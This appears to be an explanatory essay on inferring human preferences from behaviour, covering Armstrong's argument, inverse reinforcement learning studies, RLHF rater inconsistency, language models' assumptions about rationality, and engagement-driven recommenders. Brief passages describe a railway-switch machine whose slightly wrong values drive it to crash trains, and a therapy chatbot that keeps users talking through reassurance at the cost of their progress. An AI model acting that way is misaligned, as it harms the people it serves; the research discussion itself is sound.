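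Armstrong concludes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a person's preferences are an interpretation that other people adopt, not a fact about the world. A superintelligent machine could predict human behaviour perfectly and decide that humans are fully rational. "It would not be wrong," he writes. A commenter called Veedrac finds this hard to believe, arguing that anyone who denied that Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony would be making a factual mistake. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature, where simplicity can't tell us whether to number the scale upwards or downwards, but some things are still hotter than others.

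Veedrac seems right that there is more to Anna than her policy. If scientists could reliably recognise misery in a brain, they could rule out the Anna who secretly loathes tea, since she would presumably be miserable whenever she drank it. That would be a large step, but the machine's designer would still have to tell it that misery counts against an outcome. People also want many things they never expect to experience, such as their children doing well after they themselves have died.

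### Assuming that people are nearly rational

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and hands it in late. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Most people would pick the first explanation. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) to show that a model allowing only for random error can't distinguish between the two explanations.

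People make such judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to them as much as to machines, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as being roughly rational. The principle of charity is one, though its defenders intended it for interpreting speech. Armstrong says it would take very little information to exclude the three useless accounts. But others almost as bad would remain, and a designer who excluded those one by one would end up writing the sensible account by hand.

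Shah and colleagues tested two broader assumptions. They simulated 12 kinds of people walking around small grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some were rational, some shortsighted, some overconfident or underconfident, and some discounted the future hyperbolically, and each kind came with and without random errors. A neural network had to learn how a person planned and what that person wanted. All the learners in the table assumed that a person plans the same way on every grid. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by relying on what the learner had inferred.

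| What the learner assumed about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| Nearly rational to begin with, then adjusted to fit the behaviour | 86.4% |
| Nothing about rationality, but 7,000 of the 8,000 reward functions were known | 89.5% |
| Nothing further | 2.6% |

The last row is what we should expect from the theorem. The researchers then moved the walls and had each learner predict the rational person's next moves. The learner that had assumed nothing further got 72 per cent right, and none of the others did better than 64 per cent. Yet it was very poor at inferring what the person wanted, which supports Armstrong's claim that predicting behaviour and inferring wants are separate tasks.

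Learning the planner also lowered the score for the rational person. Learners that had to work out the planner themselves scored between 86 and 89 per cent, but the score rose to 98 per cent when the researchers replaced the network with an exact method of planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. However, the exact method scored only 9 per cent on a person who was rational apart from random errors.

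A designer who assumes that people are nearly rational in effect treats a strong enough bias, like that of the woman with the doughnut, as a preference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a person who fits the noisy-rational model perfectly would still have to estimate the value of every action without error. Economists often make a similar assumption, called rational expectations, that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this a strong assumption. A model that makes it cannot represent the resident who misunderstands her thermostat.

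### Knowing some preferences in advance

The learner with the highest score needed no assumption about rationality because the researchers had told it what people wanted on most of the grids. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach further. Its system learns directly from examples which behaviour goes with which reward, instead of learning how people plan and then working backwards. On Shah's grids it came close to the maximum score with every kind of person.

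They also tested it on simulated robot arms. In one experiment, the demonstrating arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A second arm, trained on the reward the system inferred from these gestures, covered on average 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for an arm trained on the true reward. Programs that tried to imitate the gestures made no progress towards the goal.

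The system also worked when the first arm reached for the wrong place, as long as the arm's error followed a rule the system could reverse. So the Anna who gets everything backwards is no longer a problem if we know what she wanted on a thousand occasions, because we can see that she chose the opposite each time and correct for it.

In both sets of experiments, those thousand answers came from the simulation, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave it as an open problem how to estimate them without a simulator. Whoever labels the examples has to make the same kind of judgement that the machine was supposed to learn. That judgement can be wrong even when what a person wants seems obvious. Economists, for example, have assumed that a player who serves in a game wants to win it, and then inferred the player's beliefs from how they play. But a father playing chess with his six-year-old may be trying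 to lose, and Alice may be doing the same at poker.

The examples also have to resemble the cases where the machine will use them. Schwarzer and colleagues require the same kind of behaviour in training as in use, and Shah and colleagues describe the assumption that people plan the same way across tasks as strong. We can probably learn very little from a man's blunders at chess about how he handles temptation. When the labelled examples left out some situations, Schwarzer's system sometimes inferred a reward that the second arm could collect without doing the task.

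### Borrowing human judgement

Armstrong thinks people understand each other because they share what he calls an empathy machine, an evolved habit of modelling other people on themselves. Grandy suggested something similar about how interpreters work. A designer could try to give a machine the same habit by training it on human judgements of what other people want.

Companies already do something like this. Suppose a social network wants to show its users less clickbait. Armstrong defines clickbait roughly as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't really want to see, so nobody can identify it from clicks alone. The programmers label some examples, train a model on them, review its mistakes and label more. At each stage they use their own sense of what users really want. Armstrong thinks this is legitimate, and perhaps the only way to do it for now, but that programmers should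 realise they are doing it, since a change that looks like a bug fix may add a value judgement.

A machine trained like this will learn its judges' blind spots along with their insight. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A machine that had learned from one group might misjudge the other with great confidence.

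### Signs of regret and signs of lying

A commenter on Armstrong's earlier essay proposed the weaker assumption that people's choices improve with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues start from a similar one. For example, a toddler offered a cupcake and a cricket might eat the cricket the first time and cry, but by the fiftieth time she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. We learn that she prefers the cupcake, and we also gain some evidence about what crying and smiling mean, which we can use in other situations.

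This is convincing for cupcakes, but it assumes that experience moves people towards what they want, and sometimes experience does the reverse. A boy coughs and feels sick after his first cigarette, and twenty years later he smokes a packet a day without complaint. On this assumption, we would conclude from his behaviour that he has discovered what he likes.

Armstrong suggests another source of evidence in *Using lying to detect human values*. We can often tell when someone is pretending to hold a value, from a hesitation or a grimace. A designer could train a machine to detect lies about facts, where we can check the truth, and then have it examine what people say about their values. This relies on the normative assumption that lying about values looks like lying about facts.

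That might catch the donor if he knows what he is doing. But a commenter objected that most people who claim values they don't live by sincerely believe they hold them, and fail to notice their own conduct. The trick with the questionnaires suggests a further problem, because people who missed the switch would have shown no sign of lying, whichever view they really held.

### How nearly right is right enough?

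Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, take it as established that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone, and ask how much harm a small error in a machine's values could do. In their example, a machine controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Position of the switches | Value to people | Value to the machine |
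|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, but it will aim for the fourth. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, any test that permits even one disagreement will accept some equally bad set of values. The number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of switches, so the share of outcomes on which the machine may disagree with people soon becomes impossibly small.

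This result is a worst case, like the regret bound. It shows that such values could pass the test, but not how often training would produce them. A normative assumption that is wrong about people in some rare situation may do no harm for years. The danger is greatest with a machine powerful enough to seek that situation out, so Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard a machine pursues its goals.

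## What do language models learn from inconsistent people?

Every method of inferring what people want relies on some assumption about how they choose. Companies that build language models make theirs when they turn people's ratings into training. They first train a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which produces a program that can continue a document but is not yet a useful assistant. Most then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, explain. It has three stages:

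1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' picks.
3. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

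P(a rater picks A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Under the noisy-rational model with k set to 1, raters should pick A 73 per cent of the time when A scores 2 and B scores 1.

A single pick doesn't show how strongly the rater preferred the answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that it doesn't show her reasons either, or whether she was expressing her own taste or a view about what is good for everyone. We can learn more from many picks, but they can still be misleading. Raters may pick A 73 per cent of the time because they all slightly prefer it, or because 73 per cent of them love it and the rest can't stand it, and both cases produce the same scores.

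The formula also can't represent a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Each ranking is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785. So although genuine cycles are uncommon in individuals, the pooled choices used to train a reward model can contain them when raters disagree.

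Under the formula, the odds that a rater picks A over B are exp(a − b). If we multiply the odds around the circle, the scores cancel:

exp(a − b) × exp(b − c) × exp(c − a) = exp(0) = 1.

If raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 2 to 1, no set of scores can fit their choices. A standard reward model computes the odds for each pair from the difference between the two scores, so its odds around this loop must multiply to 1, while the raters' odds multiply to 8. If the model sees every pair equally often, it fits the choices best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair.

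Uneven data produce a worse result. Suppose raters compare A with B 300 times, B with C 300 times, and C with A only 30 times, preferring the first answer in each pair two to one, as before. The best-fitting scores then put A first and C last, and predict that raters will pick A over C 74 per cent of the time, when they actually pick C 67 per cent of the time. Because the reward model's scores must be transitive, the two common comparisons largely determine its prediction for the rare one. A language model that maximises the score will always give answer A.

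Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, so it can't represent the cycle either.

Other methods don't give each answer its own score. In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed one called Nash learning from human feedback. They train a program to predict which of any two answers a rater would pick. They then set up a game in which two players each submit an answer, and the player whose answer the rater would pick wins. Training moves the language model towards a strategy that wins at least half the time against any other, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

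In our example, that strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who always submits A, it ties with A, wins one time in three with B, and wins two times in three with C. Counting a tie as half a win, this averages to one half. A model that always gave A would lose to C two times in three. But under this strategy, people who ask the same question get different answers at random. The method also assumes that the comparisons reflect people's real preferences, so if careless raters produced the cycle, the model would learn from their carelessness.

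### Do the ratings express preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that engineers should ask whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. To test this, they needed people who had rated the same thing twice. Most large collections of ratings don't include repeats, so they used two that do. In PRISM, people scored answers from language models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were.

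The researchers used software to find pairs with nearly the same meaning. They called a rater inconsistent on a pair if her two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This threshold is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores, so it should exclude small variations.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
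| Inconsistent pairs | 20% | 36% |
| Typical (median) rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of the pairs they scored, although only a fifth of all pairs were inconsistent. If the median covers everyone who scored a pair, the less consistent half of the raters can have scored at most 35 per cent of all pairs, because a larger share would push the overall rate above a fifth. The median therefore depends heavily on people who scored relatively few pairs, and their individual rates are rough estimates.

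The PluriHarms figure needs a different correction. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap in the scores could be reasonable. In the other three pairs, where both prompts meant the same thing, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 per cent. One person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

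In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers sorted these into four classes.

| Class | Cases | Average gap in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | "Hello", answered with an ordinary greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: she forms one on the spot | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
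| Measurement artefact: something went wrong with the task | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

One person gave all three scores for the greeting. It is hard to see what value she was expressing, though she may have had a reason the researchers couldn't see, such as comparing the greeting with other answers on the screen. By contrast, a reader can reasonably find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced on one day and evasive on another.

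These percentages describe only the 44 cases the researchers had already picked out as inconsistent, so they do not mean that 57 per cent of all ratings reflect no real attitude. The classes also depend partly on the researchers' judgement. They report that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude, but they had used the content to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences. Someone who disagreed about which topics give people a reason to care would sort the cases differently.

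Consistency tests also miss differences in how raters understand the question. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could give the same scores every time, but averaging them would still combine answers to three different questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 1,500 PRISM participants' own descriptions of what they wanted from AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Many also distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, which a rater can't express by picking one of two answers.

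### Do the inconsistencies average out?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms tended to score prompts as less harmful, so a company can't rely on collecting more ratings to cancel out the errors. The more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

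Suppose seven people rate a prompt, and four call it harmless while three call it harmful. If a company removes two of those four because they are highly inconsistent, the majority changes to harmful, three to two. A reward model trained on the filtered labels would then learn to treat the prompt as harmful instead of harmless.

Part of the correlation may come from the scale. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so strict raters could look more consistent than lenient ones even if they think no more carefully. Removing inconsistent raters could then remove a real difference of opinion along with the noise. In the study, politics, personality and demographic background explained little or none of a rater's inconsistency, so a company can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

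They leave open whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would improve a trained reward model. The 18.6 per cent figure therefore describes only the labels, and we don't know how much a language model's behaviour would change. They also accept that many raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, so their criticism applies mainly to harm, politics and other questions of value.

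A defender of current methods could reply that engineers only need a better model of noise. They could add numbers to the Bradley-Terry formula for how reliable each rater is and how unclear each prompt is. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 would get a reliability near zero on greetings, and her scores would hardly count. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that the four classes need different remedies. A company should discard a non-attitude, but it should fix the task that produces a measurement artefact. A constructed preference still carries some information, so if a rater picks A in 75 per cent of contexts, it can be reasonable to infer a weak preference for A.

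The objection seems strong for non-attitudes, since giving an empty rating no weight has the same effect as throwing it out. It is weaker for framing, because the formula would need a separate term for each wording's effect. Engineers can estimate these terms only if the same people rate several wordings, which is the kind of data Ghafouri and colleagues want companies to collect. So even engineers who prefer a better noise model have good reason to repeat some questions, which would cost far less than repeating all of them.

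### What raters think the machine can do

Even when a rater has firm values, her choice between two answers or actions may depend partly on what she believes about the machine. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If she teaches that preference to a car that drives badly, it may go over the edge.

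In their simplest model, a safe action is worth 0, while a risky action leads to a second choice that gains 10 points or loses 10. A rater who expects the machine to choose well will prefer the risky action. If the trained machine actually chooses well only 30 per cent of the time, the risky action is worth

(0.3 × 10) − (0.7 × 10) = −4,

so she has taught it to do something worse than playing safe.

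The researchers then tested whether such beliefs affect real people. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then saw pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious, and chose one clip from each pair. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen the safe drive, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

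The analysis used only choices that people said they were extremely confident about, so it may not apply to hesitant ones. It also concerns cars rather than language models. But a rater might similarly prefer an answer that says "ask a doctor" because she doubts the model's medical knowledge, rather than because she values caution for its own sake. Her choices alone don't show a reward model which reason she had, just as the heating controller's data didn't show whether someone liked heat or misunderstood thermostats.

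Telling raters about a machine's limits is sensible, but it does not guarantee better training. In a simulation with a small grid and a cliff, accurate beliefs about the machine mostly helped. When the machine made no random moves, it averaged 7.92 points if trained on raters who knew this, and 3.47 if trained on raters who believed half its moves were random. When half its moves really were random, it averaged −7.36 with accurate raters and −8.45 with raters who assumed none were. But when 10 per cent of its moves were random, it averaged 3.11 with raters who wrongly assumed none were, and only 1.47 with raters who knew the correct rate.

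### How models expect people to choose

Language models learn about people from their writing as well as their ratings. Researchers now use models to predict people's decisions and to replace participants in experiments, so it matters what kind of person a model predicts. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models available in 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles, each made by at least 15 people.

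The researchers compared the models' predictions with what people chose and with expected value, the average amount each gamble would pay. They ran most models twice, once answering immediately and once reasoning step by step.

| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering immediately | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.61 | 0.94 |
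| GPT-4 Turbo, answering immediately | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 70B, answering immediately | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning step by step | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| The people themselves | | 0.48 |

When the models reasoned, they mostly worked out which option paid more on average and predicted that people would take it. In the common ratio experiments, most people preferred 16 francs for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 21. The gamble is worth 16.80 francs on average, so a model that goes by expected value will wrongly predict that most people chose it.

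Reasoning brought the models' predictions somewhat closer to people's choices by this measure, but it also made the predictions more extreme. If 60 per cent of people choose a gamble and a model predicts that everyone will, it correctly identifies the more popular option but is wrong about 40 per cent of the people. Llama 3 70B's average squared error rose from 0.11 to 0.16 when it reasoned, even though its correlation improved. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its answers were less rational and closer to what the human participants had done.

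The correlation of 0.48 shows that the models predicted choices as if people cared about average winnings far more than they do. It doesn't measure how irrational people are, because "rational" here means choosing the option with the highest expected value, which is a narrower standard than expected utility. Someone who takes a guaranteed 16 francs may dislike risk, and expected utility theory allows for that.

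In a second experiment, the models had to infer what someone likes from what she chose. The task came from a 2017 study in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, someone who takes one sweet when she could have had two others probably likes it a lot. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a learner that assumes noisy-rational choices. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's when it reasoned step by step. This correlation fell to 0.87 when the options were electric shocks instead of sweets.

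People expect others to be more rational than they really are, and language models share that expectation. Liu and colleagues think this helps explain why models seem so human in conversation. It also creates a problem for designers who want machines to judge what people want the way humans do. If a model and a human judge both assume that choices show what people value, they may both conclude that the woman with the doughnut cares little about her health. Their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

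The study did not ask people to predict choices in the same gambles as the models, so it can't show whether the models predicted worse than a person would. Earlier research found that people also overestimate how close others are to being neutral about risk. Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to reason as people expect an assistant to reason, and a separate one to imitate what people actually do.

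### Playing against people

A guessing game also tests how models judge other people's reasoning, and some of the results come from newer models. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so the best guess would be 33. But if everyone worked that out, the best guess would be 22, then 15, and so on down to 0. To play well, a player has to estimate how many of these steps the others will take.

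In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave this game to five models and compared their guesses with those of people in classic experiments. They ran 16 versions of the game, 50 times each. HSE University in Russia, where some of the researchers work, announced the published study in *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. The announcement says that models often play "too smart" and lose. An early version of the paper, with models from 2024, gives enough detail to check this claim. We can estimate the winning number by multiplying the average human guess by the fraction, since one extra player hardly changes the average of a large group.

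| Opponents and fraction | Human average | Winning number, roughly | Average guesses of four models | Llama's average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, one-half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 10.3 to 16.9 | 42.1 |
| Undergraduates, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 9.8 to 21.2 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 13.5 to 23.7 | 41.8 |
| Audiences at game theory conferences, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 2.7 to 7.4 | 37.8 |

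The four models guessed too low against the game theorists. Against undergraduates, when the target was half the average guess, the models' average guesses were close to the target and much closer than the average student's. The small Llama model guessed too high throughout. Whether models play too smart therefore depends on the model and the opponents, and a guess below the human average is often closer to the target.

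The published version used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. Llama's average guess in the one-half game was 2.00 and Claude's was 12.72 (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*). Llama had gone from guessing far too high to far too low, while Claude was very close to 13.5. Larger Llama models guessed closer to 0 than smaller ones.

The instructions make these results harder to interpret. In the early version, the researchers told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. One model, told that it belonged to a group of intuitive thinkers, guessed 35 and wrote that it didn't want to overthink things. That looks more like playing a role than judging how well other people reason.

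With only two players and a fraction of two-thirds, the lower number always wins. If the players pick x and a larger number y, the target is (x + y)/3, which is closer to x because it lies below the midpoint, (x + y)/2. No choice can therefore do better than 0. Dolan reports that no model explained this correctly. People often miss it too. In the original experiment, only 10 per cent of undergraduates and 37 per cent of a professional audience picked 0.

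*Rationality Check!*, a 2025 benchmark, scores models as more rational the closer their guesses are to 0. Zhou, Wang and colleagues, who built it, had each model play against copies of itself, where a low guess may well be sensible, though it would usually lose against undergraduates. The researchers found that larger models were more rational overall across a wide range of tests. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025), which also had models play one another, found shallower reasoning than in experiments with people, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model and set-up. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people pick lower numbers against language models than against other people.

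### The models' own biases

A model that predicts rational choices can still make biased ones. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from 2023 and 2024 questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten about beliefs, such as how to estimate a probability. They asked each model every question 100 times.

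Kahneman and Tversky posed two versions of a choice about money. In the first, you receive 1,000 dollars and choose between another 500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of another 1,000. In the second, you receive 2,000 dollars and choose between losing 500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of losing 1,000. In both versions, you are choosing between ending up with 1,500 dollars for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

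The table shows how many questions the largest current models in the study answered mostly as people do, or mostly as the standard theory recommends.

| | Preference questions answered mostly like people (of 6) | Belief questions answered mostly rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models gave more humanlike answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 2, an older model, gave the typical human answer to only one of the six preference questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro got only two of the ten belief questions right. The same pattern appeared in two tasks closer to real finance. Larger models forecast a series of numbers more accurately, but eye-catching price movements had more influence on how much they invested in a stock, as happens with people.

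Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may be part of the reason. In their account, raters reward answers that match their own preferences, including inconsistent ones, while more data and computing power help a model answer probability questions correctly. Another possibility is that the models had read about these famous questions, along with the right answers to the probability problems and the usual human answers to the rest.

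These results seem to conflict with Liu's, since we might expect models that followed expected value in thousands of gambles to do so in Kahneman and Tversky's too. The difference may come from how the researchers asked. In Liu's study, models followed expected value closely only when they reasoned step by step, whereas Bini and colleagues asked for a choice with a brief explanation. Bini's questions were also well known, unlike most of Liu's gambles. If the way of asking explains the difference, models' preferences depend on how they are asked, much as people's do.

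Bini and colleagues also told the models to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility theory. The models' answers became only modestly more rational, and adding further useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases. Researchers could test the conjecture about RLHF by giving one model the same questions before and after it trains on ratings. If its human-like preferences come from raters, they should be weaker before the training, while its answers about probability should change much less.

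## When impulse and considered judgement conflict, which should a machine serve?

Raters have to stop and think when they compare two answers, but companies learn far more about people from behaviour that takes little thought, such as clicks and viewing time. Recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see next on a video site or news feed, mostly treat this behaviour as a record of what people want. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of Netflix, which once ran a competition to predict customers' DVD ratings. The company later found customers' behaviour more useful than their ratings and based its recommendations on that instead.

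Clicks can mislead about what people want even when nobody is tempted. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment in which some people clicked because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system designed to maximise clicks would make it harder for them to find it. Temptation makes the problem worse, because a person may click on something she had planned to avoid.

### Two selves and one user

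*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. You have eaten nearly all the potato chips in front of you, so the host refills the bowl. You may love chips, or you may have been hoping that someone would take them away. If you had finished a bowl of salad, you would probably have been glad of more. A well-meaning host who always refills the bowl can therefore make guests worse off.

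In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and watches videos one after another. If a video appeals to her impulsive self, she goes on to the next automatically. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the site at all, taking into account the time the impulsive self is likely to waste.

Let v be the average value of a video to her reflective self while she is still interested, and W the value of whatever else she could do with the time. After each video there is a chance q that she is still interested, and a chance p that the video has hooked her impulsive self. If she visits,

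expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the videos she watches while she is interested, and the second covers those she watches afterwards because she can't stop. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9.

| Chance that a video hooks her | Videos per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
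| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As a platform gradually makes its videos harder to stop watching, each visit does her less good, but her visits get longer, so the platform will conclude that she likes the changes. When the chance reaches 10 in 11, she watches 20 videos on average and gains nothing, and beyond that point she abruptly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the numbers, if a platform changes only how hard its content is to stop watching, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

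Longer visits can also be a good sign. If no video ever hooks her and better ones raise q from 0.9 to 0.95, she again watches 20 videos on average, but now her benefit is 20. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits which change it has made.

Often a change makes videos both harder to stop watching and better. Suppose the improvement is slight, so that v is 2 + 0.4p. Her benefit then rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 50 per cent, and falls after that, reaching zero when her visits average about 24 videos. So a platform would be wrong to treat every appeal to impulse as harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that it combine a model like theirs with even a small amount of other data to find out whether people keep watching on impulse or because they value the videos.

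The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so all the harm comes from misreading their behaviour. A company that earns money from attention has less reason to correct that mistake. The model's assumption that users foresee how they will behave may also be too optimistic. If the woman in the table didn't foresee her behaviour, she would keep coming back at 95 per cent, watch 29 videos a visit and lose 9 points each time, and the platform would never be warned by her leaving.

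Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences, though they acknowledge that one could instead say she has two inconsistent sets. Their assumption is a normative one of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and one could not have inferred it from the data on her viewing.

### What it takes to teach the machine

A user who knows her own weakness might try to correct the machine herself. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what she would have to do. In one example, a woman opens a music service at work to hear calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She decides on reflection whether to play what the service suggests, but once the music starts, how long she listens depends on impulse. The service is designed to keep her listening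 for as long as possible.

Suppose she plays 20 songs on average once the singer comes on, but only 5 when the music is calm. If she accepts every suggestion, the service has no reason to offer calm music. To change that, she must turn the singer down more than three times in four, so that suggesting the singer leads to fewer than 5 songs on average.

Refusing costs her something, because she does enjoy the singer. Say that each time she accepts, calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 9. Suppose also that one refusal would be enough to make the service switch to calm music for good. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and 10 at every later step. If she accepts, she gets 9 at every step. Let g be the weight she gives to each step compared with the one before. Refusing is better for her only if

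10g/(1 − g) > 9/(1 − g),

so g must be above 0.9. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − g), which is roughly how many steps ahead she takes into account. The condition becomes

horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer) = 10/(10 − 9) = 10 steps.

If the singer were worth only 5 to her, a horizon of just over 2 steps would be enough. She therefore has to look furthest ahead when the temptation is almost as good as what she really wants, though that is also when she loses least by giving in.

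A woman with a shorter horizon will accept the singer every time, and Shirali says the service has then in effect aligned her with its own goal. These thresholds apply when listeners who want calm music are too few to influence what the service offers by default. If there are enough of them, it will suggest calm music from the start.

Shirali shows that a small, costly signal, such as an extra click on a button that means "not interested", makes the task easier. She can press the button to show what she wants while still playing the singer slightly less than one time in four, so she gives up less enjoyment. If the click costs her 0.25 points, the horizon she needs is

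[10 − (9 × 5/20 − 0.25)] / (10 − 9) = 8 steps.

The fraction 5/20 compares how long each kind of music keeps her listening. If the singer kept her listening for 10 songs instead of 20, the button would reduce the horizon to 5.75 steps, but if the singer kept her listening for 100, the button would reduce it only to 9.8. So the button helps least with the content that is hardest to stop.

Shirali assumes that users know how much each option is worth to them and that the service knows how they behave. Even if both assumptions hold, the method requires foresight, which these users often lack. He also mentions a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by reassuring its users, even if this delays their progress. Someone who needs therapy seems badly placed to train the chatbot out of this by refusing to talk to it.

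### Recovering the preferences behind the mistakes

Economists had already faced a similar problem in judging which policies benefit people who choose inconsistently. One remedy is to work out what a person would prefer if she made no errors. Critics call this preference purification. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein took this to mean what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and complete self-control. The remedy works well for the resident who misunderstands her thermostat, since she would choose 20 degrees if someone explained it to her. It is harder to apply to the woman with the doughnut, because she already has all the relevant information.

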